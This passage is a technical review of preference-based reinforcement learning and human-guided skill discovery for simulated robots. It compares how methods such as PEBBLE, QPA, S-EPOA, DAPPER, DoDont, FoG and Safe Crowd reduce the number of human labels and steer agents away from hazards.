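A single reward function fits all three results exactly. If sitting scores 0 and running and jumping each score $\log 3$, or about 1.1, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that running and jumping each beat sitting with probability $3/(3+1)$, or 75%, and that running beats jumping with probability 50%. Someone who has no separate goals and likes running and jumping equally would give the same answers, so no number of comparisons among these three behaviours could tell the two people apart.

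The objection has limits, since the learned reward in this example correctly scores running and jumping equally and puts both above sitting. But it doesn't capture that running and jumping are different kinds of skill, or that the labeller wants some of each. Sixteen running skills would get the same alignment reward as eight running and eight jumping skills. Whether the robot learns to jump then depends on the diversity reward, which may well favour running because a running robot covers more ground.

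The problem gets worse if the labeller slightly prefers one behaviour, because HaSD applies the same alignment reward to every code $z$. If running and jumping earn equal diversity rewards but running has a slightly higher alignment reward, running is the better choice for every skill, so the agent is trained never to jump.

In their experiment with 2 to 16 kinds of behaviour, Hussonnois and colleagues extended HaSD to handle several preferences, to make the comparison fairer. Each query concerned one kind that the program had selected beforehand. HaSD was therefore no longer limited to one ranking of everything, so the experiment doesn't directly test the objection to a single ranking. HaSD's poor results with many kinds are better evidence of how thinly the labels were spread. If the 1,400 labels were divided evenly, each kind would get 700 with 2 kinds and about 88 with 16.

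### The case for comparisons

Skill discovery needs many fewer labels if people don't have to rank every behaviour. A reward model generalises from the states in its training data to similar ones. If it learns from a few collisions that low lidar readings near a hazard are bad, it can apply this to thousands of segments that nobody has watched. Avoiding hazards also requires much less information than ranking all the safe routes. The 525 bits needed to rank 100 segments are therefore a poor estimate of what skill discovery needs. If they were a good estimate, it would be hard to explain how 900 comparisons were enough to teach a robot to do a backflip.

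Generalisation helps less when the wanted behaviours have little in common. Experience with several hazards probably helps with learning to avoid another one, but comparisons about running may not help much with learning what makes a good jump.

Comparisons also don't require people to invent a scale and use it consistently, because they judge a segment against the other one on the screen instead of a standard in their head. Kaufmann and colleagues say that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings and reduce bias, inconsistency and subjectivity.

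In the user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), participants either chose between two trajectories, with an option for "About Equal", or used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one. They found choosing slightly but consistently easier. However, the paper concludes that the slider performed significantly better on quantitative measures overall, although in one test the rewards learned from the two kinds of feedback did not differ significantly.

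Comparisons can also provide information that other feedback doesn't. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) reports simulations in eight small grid worlds in which a program chose whether to ask for demonstrations or comparisons. Demonstrations were very informative at first but soon added little. Comparisons provided more information in the end, though less efficiently. The best approach was to start with demonstrations and then refine the reward with comparisons. That approach is harder to apply to skill discovery, because a person would have to demonstrate behaviour that the agent is supposed to find for itself.

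### What theory says about the number of queries

Theorists study how the number of comparisons grows with the difficulty of the problem, which they call query complexity. Two papers give bounds for reinforcement learning. Both assume that somebody has already described each state and action with a list of $d$ numbers, or features, $f(s,a)$, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(s,a) = \theta^\top f(s,a)$$

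The program is given the features and has to learn the weights $\theta$ from comparisons. For a robot, the features might be its speed, its height and its distance from the nearest hazard.

Wu and Sun also assume that the environment's dynamics are linear in these features. In each round, their algorithm runs the latest policy and the previous one, then draws pairs of plausible reward models at random. It asks for a comparison only if the models' average disagreement about the two trajectories exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The number of queries is at most

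$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{d^4(\kappa + B^2)^2}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

where $B$ limits the size of the weights and the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of features multiplies the bound by 16. Note that $\epsilon$ is the threshold for asking, not the error of the final policy.

The constant $\kappa$ measures how hard it is to infer the size of a reward difference from people's choices. If the sums can differ by at most $H$, the Bradley–Terry model gives

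$$\kappa = 2 + e^H + e^{-H}$$

This is about 5 for $H = 1$, 150 for $H = 5$ and 22,000 for $H = 10$. When the sums differ by 10, the labeller picks the better segment 99.995% of the time. A difference of 9 would produce almost the same answers, so comparisons show which segment is better but very little about the size of the gap.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption about linear dynamics. Instead, they assume access to a reinforcement-learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward they give it. They also assume that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. Their algorithm then needs

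$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{\kappa d^3}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

rounds, with one query each, to find a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Doubling the number of features multiplies this bound by 8, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by 4. The two formulas can't be compared directly, because $\epsilon$ means different things in them.

These are upper bounds, so a real problem may need far fewer queries. Wu and Sun say their bound's dependence on $d$ may be loose. They also cite a lower bound by Sekhari and others that involves regret, the total reward lost during training compared with the best policy. In the worst case, an algorithm that keeps regret over $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible, must make a number of queries proportional to $T$.

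Schlaginhaufen and colleagues found that typical cases can be easier. They collected pairs in batches and requested preferences only for those that were most informative about the weights. On a task where a cart balances a pole, this method reached the highest performance of their three variants with far fewer queries. The task was simple, and a program generated the preferences.

Skill discovery violates several of the assumptions. The least realistic may be that the features are known. HaSD trains a neural network on the robot's observations without specifying distance from a hazard as a relevant feature. Giving each combination of state and action its own feature always satisfies the assumption, but it makes $d$ very large. A room with 100 cells and four possible moves would have 400 features, so $d^3 = 400^3$, or 64 million.

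Wu and Sun extend their analysis to nonlinear rewards by replacing $d$ with the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of examples in which each adds information that the earlier ones did not. Their examples of models with a small eluder dimension include linear functions and some closely related functions, but not the deep networks that skill discovery uses.

Both papers also assume one fixed reward and aim for one good policy. A person who wants several kinds of behaviour may need a separate reward for each. If these rewards share nothing and the program learns them one at a time, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of behaviours, which is manageable for four but takes a lot of labelling for forty. Rewards that share features could need fewer queries, since a comparison about falling over while running may also help with jumping.

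Skill discovery fits the theory rather well in one respect. The version of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' algorithm that finds a good final policy draws reward weights at random and trains a policy for each draw. Most of these policies are poor, but they behave differently enough to produce informative comparisons. METRA and LSD similarly draw a code $z$ and reward movement in that direction, but their choice of direction does not depend on what the labeller's answers have left uncertain.

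## Getting more from each comparison, 2021–2025

HaSD shows the labeller random pairs of segments and uses the answers only to train the reward model. Since 2021, researchers who teach robots one task at a time have got more out of each answer by letting the agent practise before the first question, reusing old experience, generating extra labels automatically, or choosing the pairs more carefully. Most of their experiments measure how well one policy learns one task. In skill discovery, the reward model has to score many behaviours accurately, so these techniques may save fewer labels.

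### Reusing experience and labels

Most later methods start from PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021. Its agent first explores without labels, earning a reward for visiting many different states, so that the first comparisons show people a range of behavior and not just twitching. PEBBLE also recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes, which takes computing time but no labels. This matters because the policy learns from stored experience. If the reward model first gave a stumble 0.8 and lowered this to 0.2 after more comparisons, the policy would otherwise keep learning from the outdated 0.8.

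HaSD already gets its early practice from skill discovery. Recalculating stored rewards also works for HaSD, because the recalculation doesn't depend on which skill produced the experience.

PEBBLE still needed many labels for hard tasks. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) report that it took 25,000 labels to learn to open a drawer and up to 50,000 for some other robot-arm tasks, all supplied by a program. They also found that PEBBLE's initial exploration helped little with robot arms, probably because an arm has to reach and handle particular objects before its behaviour becomes informative.

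SURF, a 2022 extension of PEBBLE, creates labels without asking anyone. The reward model predicts which segment in an unlabelled pair would be preferred, and SURF uses the prediction as a label if the model is confident enough. It also cuts shorter pieces out of labelled segments and gives them the same label. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) ran SURF as a baseline in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, requiring at least 99% confidence and cutting 60-step segments to 45–55 steps. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 99% confidence means that the two segments' predicted total rewards differ by at least 4.6.

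The automatic labels are riskier when the agent keeps discovering new behaviour. If early comparisons favoured speed, the reward model may predict with 99% probability that a fast roll beats a slow walk, even if a person would prefer the walk. SURF would then add the wrong label to the training data and treat it like a human one. Cutting segments can also separate a label from its cause. If a robot loses a comparison because it touches a hazard at step 58, a piece that ends at step 50 is still labelled as the loser but contains only safe behaviour.

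### Starting with a trained reward model

Hejna and Sadigh's approach was to train the reward model on earlier tasks, so that a new task needs only a small correction. They used an existing technique called model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for starting weights $\psi$ that are easy to adapt:

$$\min_\psi \sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \eta \nabla L_i(\psi)\big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the usual comparison loss on the labels for task $i$. The expression in brackets gives the weights after one training step of size $\eta$ on that task. The best starting weights under this formula are therefore those that predict everyone's answers well after a little more training, not necessarily before it. On a new task, the program returns to these starting weights after every labelling session and adapts them to all the answers collected so far.

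Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained the model on ten robot-arm tasks, such as opening windows, and tested it on six others. With a twentieth of PEBBLE's labels, it reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of the six. A twentieth of 50,000 labels is still 2,500, but some tasks took far fewer. After training on ten other speeds, a simulated cheetah learned to run at 1.5 metres per second from about 100 comparisons, while PEBBLE fell well short with 1,000.

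The method was also tested with people, which few of these studies do. Four people who knew the field taught a simulated arm to reach a hidden goal, giving 48 answers for each policy. All four got better results with the pre-trained model than with PEBBLE. Performance declined once fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward. In a separate test, one expert trained four policies at once on each of four tasks. Answering the questions took between 22 minutes and about an hour per task, including time spent waiting for the agents to train.

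This method comes closest to what a set of skills needs, because labels for one behaviour reduce the number needed for another. But this requires a large supply of earlier labels. Each of the ten tasks had 25 variations with 6,000 simulated comparisons each, for a total of 1.5 million. Someone with a new robot and no reward functions has no comparable supply. Hejna and Sadigh also expect a model trained from scratch to do better when the new task differs greatly from the old ones. Skill discovery produces behaviours that differ in this way, and a reward model pre-trained on walking and running may not be much help in judging a cheetah that rolls.

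### Asking about what the agent does now

Many programs train several reward models, usually three, and have people compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. Researchers had repeatedly found that this helped only a little, though it should improve the reward model faster than choosing pairs at random.

Hu and colleagues identified one reason, which they call query-policy misalignment. The chosen segments may show behaviour that the agent has since abandoned, so the answers improve the reward model in places the policy no longer visits. They demonstrated this on a task in which a point had to cross a square to reach a goal in the corner. The labeller answered only eight questions, each comparing two five-step segments. Selecting segments at random or by disagreement tended to produce ones far from the current policy's path. Choosing recent segments instead made the agent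 learn considerably faster.

A simple bound helps explain this. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Let $\delta$ be the error in the network that predicts total future reward, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Then the error in the policy's estimated value is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \delta$$

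With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 contributes at most 1 to the value error. Errors in states that the policy never visits contribute nothing, so correcting them doesn't help the current policy.

Hu and colleagues' full method, QPA, draws its questions from the most recent trajectories, only ten in most tasks. It also takes half of the policy's training data from recent experience and cuts 20 shorter pairs out of each labelled pair. The table compares QPA with PEBBLE and SURF given the same number of labels, with results averaged over five runs.

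| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Robot arm, opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |

QPA did best on every task, though its results varied widely between runs, especially with the robot arm. SURF's extra labels helped a lot on the walker task but seem to have done some harm on the cheetah and drawer tasks. Choosing recent segments, without QPA's other changes, also improved PEBBLE considerably on three locomotion tasks. Performance fell when Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history.

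These experiments used a simulated labeller that never makes mistakes, because it adds up the rewards in each segment. Two recent segments from the same policy often look alike and would be hard for a person to judge, so QPA's advantage could be smaller with human labellers.

Drawing random pairs only from recent experience would help HaSD with behaviour that appears late. In the earlier example of a behaviour that appeared at step 100,000, this would raise the number of useful questions in the last session from about 7 to about 23 out of 128.

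But ten trajectories are too few for a policy with many skills. If each trajectory uses a random code out of 16, only seven or eight of the codes will appear on average. The bound is also less reassuring, because $\epsilon$ is now an average over all the skills. If the reward model is exactly right for 15 equally common skills and wrong by 0.16 per step for the last, the average error is only 0.01. For that last skill alone, however, the reward error can raise the value error by as much as 16, instead of 1. Drawing recent segments from each code in turn could address this. With HaSD's simulated robots, a session of 280 questions shows 560 segments, enough for 35 from each of 16 codes.

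### Using skills to ask clearer questions

*S-EPOA* uses a set of skills to find better comparisons, and then learns one task. This reverses the usual approach, taken by HaSD, of using comparisons to improve a set of skills.

The agent first discovers skills without labels. *S-EPOA* does this with APS, a method that rewards a skill for following its code through a learned space and for reaching rarely visited states. A second network, $R(z)$, then learns to predict the total reward that each skill would earn under the current reward model, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. To choose a question, the program draws random pairs of segments from skills $z_0$ and $z_1$ and picks the pair with the highest score:

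$$\big(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\big)\,\big(1 + \mathrm{Var}(P)\big)$$

The first factor is large when the two skills should earn very different rewards. The second is large when the reward models disagree about the answer, with the variance again rescaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose one pair of skills has a reward difference of 0.1 and the maximum disagreement of 1, while another has a difference of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.5. The first pair scores $1.1 \times 2 = 2.2$ and the second scores $1.8 \times 1.5 = 2.7$, so the second is chosen. Selecting by disagreement alone would choose the first pair, which a person would probably find harder to judge.

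The main experiments used a simulated labeller that answers at random when the total rewards of two trajectories differ by less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the average over the last ten trajectories. The paper calls $\varepsilon$ the error rate, but it isn't the share of wrong answers. If recent trajectories average 500 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the labeller guesses whenever the totals differ by less than 150. The table gives the share of questions that the labeller could answer without guessing at that setting.

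| Task | Chosen by disagreement | Chosen by S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% |
| Two-legged walker, running | 24% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 36% | 38% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 25% | 29% |

When a question is too close to call, its label is effectively a coin flip, which is still right half the time. S-EPOA therefore reduces the share of wrong labels from about 34% to 26% for the cheetah, but only from about 37% to 36% for the running four-legged robot. More than half of the questions remain too close to call, even though S-EPOA is designed to avoid them.

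S-EPOA nevertheless learned better than PEBBLE, SURF and two other methods on most tasks, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Better questions can't fully explain this, because S-EPOA also gave its agent between 500,000 and 1 million steps of practice before the first label, compared with 9,000 for PEBBLE. In a test on the running four-legged robot, this practice improved the results a good deal even when the program chose questions by disagreement. Choosing questions by skill improved them further.

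The saving in labels was moderate. In one test with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, S-EPOA earned an average reward of 444 with 500 labels, about the same as SURF's 438 with 1,000. The difference between the two methods at any budget was usually smaller than the variation between runs. The locomotion tasks took 1,000 or 2,000 labels each, but the robot-arm tasks took 30,000, which would take a person 100 hours at 12 seconds per label. In the only human check of the chosen questions, the researchers themselves gave only 20 answers per run. Their answers matched the true reward more often for S-EPOA's pairs than for pairs chosen by three other methods.

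S-EPOA worked about as well with DIAYN's skills as with APS's, and it would be fairly easy to add to HaSD, which already has a code for every segment. But $R(z)$ depends on the reward model it is supposed to correct. If the model wrongly rates rolling as highly as running, the predicted difference is zero and the pair gets a low score unless the reward models disagree strongly, even though comparing the two would reveal the mistake. For a single task, this mistake matters only if the agent is likely to settle on rolling. S-EPOA tries 50 random codes, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward and trains the policy to do the task with it. HaSD keeps all its skills, so a wrong score for any of them matters.

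### Learning which pairs people can judge

Kadokawa and colleagues' method, DAPPER, uses "can't decide" answers, which the reward model doesn't use, to train a second network, $D$. This network estimates whether a person could say which of two walking styles is better.

DAPPER also trains a new policy from scratch after every ten questions. A policy that continues from the previous one tends to keep its habits, so the next pairs look much like the last ones. Each question then compares the newest policy with an older one. The newest policy trains on

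$$r = (1-\beta)\, r^H + \beta\, r^D$$

where $r^H$ comes from the learned preferences and $r^D$ is the average of $D$ over comparisons with all the earlier policies. With $\beta = 0.6$, the value that Kadokawa and colleagues used, the policy gets more credit for being easy to compare than for doing what people want.

Kadokawa and colleagues' simulated labeller measured how far a robot's body height and tilt were from a target and declared a tie when two policies were about equally far from it. They based three thresholds for a tie on answers from five people. At the strictest threshold, DAPPER reached the target, while a method that took both segments from one policy did not reach it within 2,000 questions. DAPPER needed more than three times as many questions without the reward $r^D$. They estimate that DAPPER needs about a tenth as many labels as earlier methods, though this still means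 hundreds.

DAPPER's method of choosing older policies may have contributed little. It picks an older policy with probability proportional to $\exp(0.001 \times D)$. $D$ is a probability, so if the program follows the printed formula, the most favoured policy is at most 0.1% more likely to be picked than the least favoured. In that case, the benefit comes mainly from how DAPPER trains policies.

Retraining is slow, but needing fewer labels made up for it here. Each round took 13 to 14 minutes, including the little more than one minute a person would need to give ten answers. Even the fastest version of the single-policy method took about twice as long in total to reach the target. The trade-off would be different for HaSD, where one run takes 24 to 72 hours, so ten runs in sequence, one for each labelling session, would take 10 to 30 days. HaSD also has less need for repeated runs, because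 changing the code already makes the same policy behave differently.

The reward $r^D$ is more interesting for skill discovery. Unlike DIAYN's diversity reward, it relies on human judgement, so a difference that people can't see earns no reward. But people also answer "can't decide" when they like a gallop and a crawl equally, and $r^D$ then pushes the policy away from that pair. Skills trained this way would tend to differ in quality, but the user wants several good skills of different kinds.

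DAPPER also relied on at most six hand-picked features, and it needed more labels as the number of features grew. Kadokawa and colleagues note that hand-picked features leave out subtler preferences, such as those about smoothness or style.

### Choosing pairs by movement

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) chooses questions about robot arms without predicting anyone's answer. From a random batch of pairs, it first keeps the 30% in which the gripper moves around most, then selects those in which the gripper moves in different directions in the two behaviors. As a result, people are rarely asked about an arm that hovers in one place.

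SENIOR also changes how the agent explores. It gives a bonus for positions that occur often in the preference data relative to how often they occur in the agent's own experience. Like CDP's exploration reward, this draws the agent towards places that people seem to like but that it has rarely visited. The bonus shrinks over time, so the learned reward eventually dominates.

SENIOR raised PEBBLE's average success rate from 53% to 86% on six simulated tasks, using 250 labels for four of them and 1,000 for the other two. Combined with a different preference-learning algorithm, it reached 97%. That version learned to lock a door almost perfectly from 250 labels, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. Selecting pairs by movement and changing the exploration each helped on its own.

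Ni and colleagues argue that their pairs are easier for people to judge, but a simulated labeller provided every label, normally without mistakes. How easy a pair is to judge makes no difference to such a labeller, so the improvement must have another cause, perhaps that segments with movement provide more information about the task. When 10% of the labels were wrong, performance dropped sharply even though the program still chose pairs by movement.

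HaSD would probably gain less from choosing pairs this way. Its diversity reward already makes skills travel in different directions, so random pairs often have the contrast that SENIOR selects for. That contrast also helps only when the labeller cares about direction, as with an arm reaching for a door handle but not a robot that just has to avoid hazards.

### From one task to many skills

A method that needs few labels per task can still need many in total when a robot has to learn many tasks. If each of 16 unrelated behaviours took 250 labels, as locking a door did with SENIOR, the total would be 4,000, more than the 2,800 HaSD used for one preference that covered all its skills. One shared reward model is therefore better for a robot that only has to avoid hazards, and the main task is to find segments that reveal the model's remaining errors.

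Where behaviours do need separate rewards, only Hejna and Sadigh's method is designed to reuse what people teach it about one behaviour when learning the next. It needed about 100 labels to teach a cheetah a new task, but that task was just the old one at a different speed, and skill discovery looks for behaviours that have much less in common.

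## Guidance from videos, foundation models and existing preference data, 2024–2026

HaSD needs a labeller ten times during each training run. Choosing better questions can shorten these labelling sessions but doesn't remove them. Three methods from 2024 to 2026 don't need anyone during training, because people supply the guidance beforehand. DoDont learns from short videos, FoG learns from written descriptions that a large pretrained model applies, and Safe Crowd Preference-based RL learns from comparisons that many people have already made.

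### DoDont: learning from a few videos

*Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts with two small sets of videos. The "do" videos show behaviour the user wants, such as running, and the "don't" videos show behaviour the user wants to avoid. A classifier $\hat p(s,s')$ learns to predict whether a pair of neighbouring frames $(s,s')$ comes from a "do" video ($y=1$) or a "don't" video ($y=0$). It is trained in the same way as SkiP's filter but scores single steps instead of whole recordings, and it stays fixed once skill discovery begins.

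DoDont builds on METRA, which lets the function $\phi$ move by at most 1 per time step. Kim and colleagues first replaced this limit with the classifier's output:

$$\|\phi(s') - \phi(s)\| \le \hat p(s,s')$$

If a running step scores 0.9 and a flipping step 0.1, a skill can cover up to 180 units in 200 steps by running but only 20 by flipping. Running therefore earns far more reward. The drawback is that the classifier has no effect on the policy until $\phi$ has learned to obey the new limit, and in tests the robot spent a long time unable to stand. The final version keeps METRA's limit of 1 and multiplies the reward instead:

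$$r = \hat p(s,s')\,(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$$

Kim and colleagues derive this version from the first by rescaling $\phi$, but the two are not quite equivalent because $\hat p$ changes from step to step. In METRA, moving out and back gives no net reward. With the weights, a skill that runs out with a weight of 0.9 and rolls back with a weight of 0.1 gains a net reward of 0.8 per unit of distance, so moving back and forth can be rewarded. This doesn't seem to have affected the learned skills much, since DoDont's running robots covered more ground than METRA's.

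Most experiments used four videos of each kind. When the "do" videos showed running and the "don't" videos showed random movement, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run upright, whereas one trained with METRA mostly rolled. The robot trained with videos ran in all directions, although the videos showed only a few. Even one video of each kind was enough to teach it to run. The "don't" videos also mattered. When Kim and colleagues raised every score below 0.5 to 0.5, which kept the classifier from strongly discouraging any behavior, the robot took much longer to learn.

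DoDont also learned to run without rolling or flipping when the "don't" videos showed those movements. A hand-written reward for running minus a penalty for flipping failed on the cheetah, because ordinary running sometimes triggered the penalty. In another test, where the left half of the floor was hazardous, DoDont mostly kept to the right half, but a hand-written rule that scored safe places 1 and hazardous places 0 did better. Videos seem most useful when the rule is hard to write down.

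In the hazard test, Kim and colleagues also compared multiplying METRA's reward by the classifier's output with adding the two, which is how HaSD uses its reward model. None of the additive versions did as well as multiplication, although they concede that careful tuning might close the gap.

### Where the videos come from

Making even eight videos requires a robot that already behaves well. Kim and colleagues got their running videos by training agents on the true task reward for more than 2 million steps. A user without a reward function would need another source, such as a person steering the robot. For a kitchen task, Kim and colleagues used an entire public data set of recordings as the "do" videos. They acknowledge that videos of the same robot in the same setting are not readily available in practice, and suggest learning from general video instead.

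The videos reflect the preferences of whoever chose them, but they don't show which feature that person cared about. If the robot always runs north in the "do" videos, the classifier may learn to reward going north. The coloured floor that lets METRA locate a robot in camera images creates the same problem, because a classifier can separate the two sets of videos by floor colour and ignore the robot's posture. Kim and colleagues avoided this by showing the classifier images with a plain floor and giving the policy the robot's position and joint angles as numbers.

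Yang and colleagues tested DoDont without this workaround, using coloured images for both the classifier and the policy. The cheetah flipped in more than 35% of episodes. The classifier had learned to rely on floor colour and gave high scores to bad postures it hadn't seen in training. This set-up was harder than the one DoDont was designed for, but it shows that when an agent discovers behaviour that neither set of videos contains, the classifier still scores it and can be wrong, with nobody there to correct it.

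### FoG: scoring states with a pretrained model

In FoG (Foundation model Guided skill discovery), the user describes the wanted and unwanted behaviour in words instead of providing videos. A pretrained model scores each state the agent reaches, and this score multiplies METRA's reward, as the classifier's output does in DoDont.

When the state is a list of numbers, Yang and colleagues give ChatGPT or Claude a description of the robot and its state and ask it to write a short Python function. For HalfCheetah, the function checks whether the angle of the robot's front tip exceeds 90 degrees. For Ant, it checks whether the robot is in the northern half of the floor. The language model writes the function only once, so scoring millions of states takes very little compute. With these functions, the cheetah learned not to roll and Ant always went north. But a person could have written either rule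 in one line, so the tests provide little evidence about how well the method handles preferences that are hard to program.

For camera images, Yang and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP turns the image and two descriptions, such as "the simulated two-leg robot stands normally" and "the simulated two-leg robot flips over", into lists of numbers called embeddings. The score depends on which description is closer to the image:

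$$f(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(E_s, E_{\text{good}}) > \cos(E_s, E_{\text{bad}}) \\ c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $E$ is an embedding and the cosine measures similarity. The constant $c$ sets how much reward remains in unwanted states and was 0 in the main experiments.

Yang and colleagues also tried a gradual score, $e^{g}/(e^{g}+e^{b})$, where $g$ and $b$ are the similarities to the good and bad descriptions. It worked poorly, probably because small differences in similarity barely change the reward. If $g$ is 0.27 and $b$ is 0.25, the score is 0.505, and if the values are swapped, it is 0.495. The all-or-nothing score separates these two cases completely.

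### What FoG learned and where it failed

In the cheetah test with images, FoG flipped less than the other methods that learned to travel and covered about as much ground. Yang and colleagues also trained DoDont on videos whose frames CLIP had sorted with about 70% accuracy. That version flipped in 50% of episodes, still less often than METRA. The original DoDont videos came from trained FoG agents, so the comparison with the original DoDont relied on a robot that already behaved well.

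In the hazard tests, the right side of the floor was off limits to the cheetah and one corner to a four-legged robot. Yang and colleagues had to describe these areas by floor colour, because the images contained no other sign of direction. FoG clearly favoured the safe areas, but a hand-written rule again did best. DoDont did well with the four-legged robot but not with the cheetah, where its classifier gave uncertain predictions for states near the start.

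FoG has a clearer advantage when people can recognise a behaviour but can't easily define it. Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid to look "twisted", then showed pairs of videos from FoG and METRA to ten people, who picked FoG's as more twisted 90% of the time. This took a few human judgements, all made after training to check the result.

Its failures mostly came from restricting the agent too much:

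- With $c=0$, a four-legged robot that was supposed to avoid flipping stayed near its starting point and still flipped in some episodes. With $c=0.1$, it stopped flipping and travelled much farther.
- When the cheetah had to avoid both flipping and the right side of the floor, it learned not to flip but ignored the second instruction.
- A robot arm in a kitchen moved to different areas depending on the description, but Yang and colleagues found no way to use these skills to solve tasks better.

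The score depends on both the user's descriptions and what CLIP learned to associate with those words. It also puts every image into one of two categories, so a cheetah sliding along on its belly must count as either standing normally or flipping over, though it is doing neither. Because FoG scores one state at a time, it can miss problems with how a movement develops over time.

Another weakness of multiplication, in both FoG and DoDont, is that it can withhold reward in a hazard but can't impose a penalty. Suppose an episode lasts 75 steps and a hazard five steps wide blocks the way. Going straight through earns nothing for the five steps in the hazard and up to 70 for the rest. A detour that adds eight steps leaves the agent at most 67 steps from its start, so it earns at most 67. So the agent learns to cross the hazard, even with the strictest setting, $c=0$. HaSD can prevent this by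 giving its negative rewards more weight. The published hazard tests don't reveal the problem because they put whole sides or corners of the floor off limits instead of placing hazards between the agent and safe ground.

### Safe Crowd: reusing many people's comparisons

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, return to pairwise comparisons but reuse them across many tasks. They assume that people who want different things from a robot still agree about what is dangerous. One person may want it to run fast and another to stand still, but neither wants it to leave the track. Their method, Safe Crowd Preference-based RL, is meant to carry this agreement over to new tasks whose reward functions don't include safety.

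One approach is to train a single reward model on everybody's answers and add its output to the new task's reward. This may conflict with the new task, because the model also learns what people want the robot to do. If one group supplies most of the answers, its goals dominate. The user also has to choose how much weight to give the learned reward, as with HaSD's $\alpha$.

Lin and Brown instead learn a separate skill for each kind of goal. The program doesn't know what each person wants, so an encoder $q(z|D_i)$ infers a code $z$ from a set $D_i$ of 16 comparisons by the same person. A reward model $\hat r(s,a,z)$ then has to predict the answers given the code. Training maximises

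$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|D_i)}\Big[\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)\in D_i} \log P(y|\sigma^1,\sigma^2,z)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|D_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with rewards that now depend on $z$. The second keeps the codes close to a fixed distribution $p(z)$. If one person always prefers fast segments and another slow ones, a single reward model can't predict both sets of answers, so the encoder learns to give the two people different codes.

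A policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ then learns to act on the preferences behind each code. Safe-VPL trains the policy on recorded experience, using the learned rewards. Safe-CPL trains it directly on the comparisons, assuming that people compare regret instead of summed reward. Unlike METRA, neither version rewards skills for being different. The skills vary because people disagree, so a crowd with only one goal would produce only one skill.

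For a new task, the policy stays fixed and a second, high-level policy chooses a code at every time step. The high-level policy trains only on the task reward and a term that discourages unusual codes. It could, for example, produce a medium speed by combining what the fixed policy learned from people who wanted fast movement and others who wanted slow movement.

### Why the combined skills should be safe

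The safety argument has four steps:

1. If entering a dangerous state is bad enough, everyone prefers any safe segment to any unsafe one.
2. With unlimited data, the learned rewards therefore rank safe segments above unsafe ones for every code.
3. A policy that is optimal for any of these rewards avoids danger whenever it can.
4. Danger is a property of single steps, so switching between safe skills is also safe.

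For the first step, Lin and Brown require the penalty for one dangerous step to exceed $2TR$, where $T$ is the number of steps in a segment and $R$ is the largest size of the goal reward per step. Their experiments don't meet this condition. In the Run task, a ball has to move at a target speed without crossing two walls. The goal reward is at most 1 per step and segments last 64 steps, so the penalty should exceed 128. Lin and Brown used 10 because larger penalties made exploration much harder.

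The difference affects the labels. Suppose a simulated person wants a speed of 5. A segment at that speed with one dangerous step totals $64-10=54$, while standing still safely totals about 5, so the simulated person prefers the dangerous segment. The skills can still turn out safe, because moving at the right speed without crossing a wall totals 64, more than either. But this depends on the task, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

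The fourth step fails for limits on total exposure. In Lin and Brown's example, two skills each incur a cost of 1, one at the first time step and the other at the second. Each skill stays within a limit of 1, but switching from the first to the second can bring the total to 2.

### Results and the number of comparisons

Lin and Brown tested the method in six simulated environments. The table shows the averages when the high-level policy learned from recorded data. A task reward of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 1 to an oracle with access to the safety rule. A safety cost of 1 corresponds to an agent trained on the task reward alone.

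| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus one reward model, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Both versions also remained effective when one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as each of the others. They did worst on safety in Reach, where six hazards appeared in random places in each episode. Safe-VPL's safety cost there was 17% of that from training on the task reward alone, compared with 4% for the oracle. The skills transferred to new tasks to varying degrees. Ant was trained on preferences for four directions and tested on 40, whereas HalfCheetah was tested on the same two directions that its labels covered.

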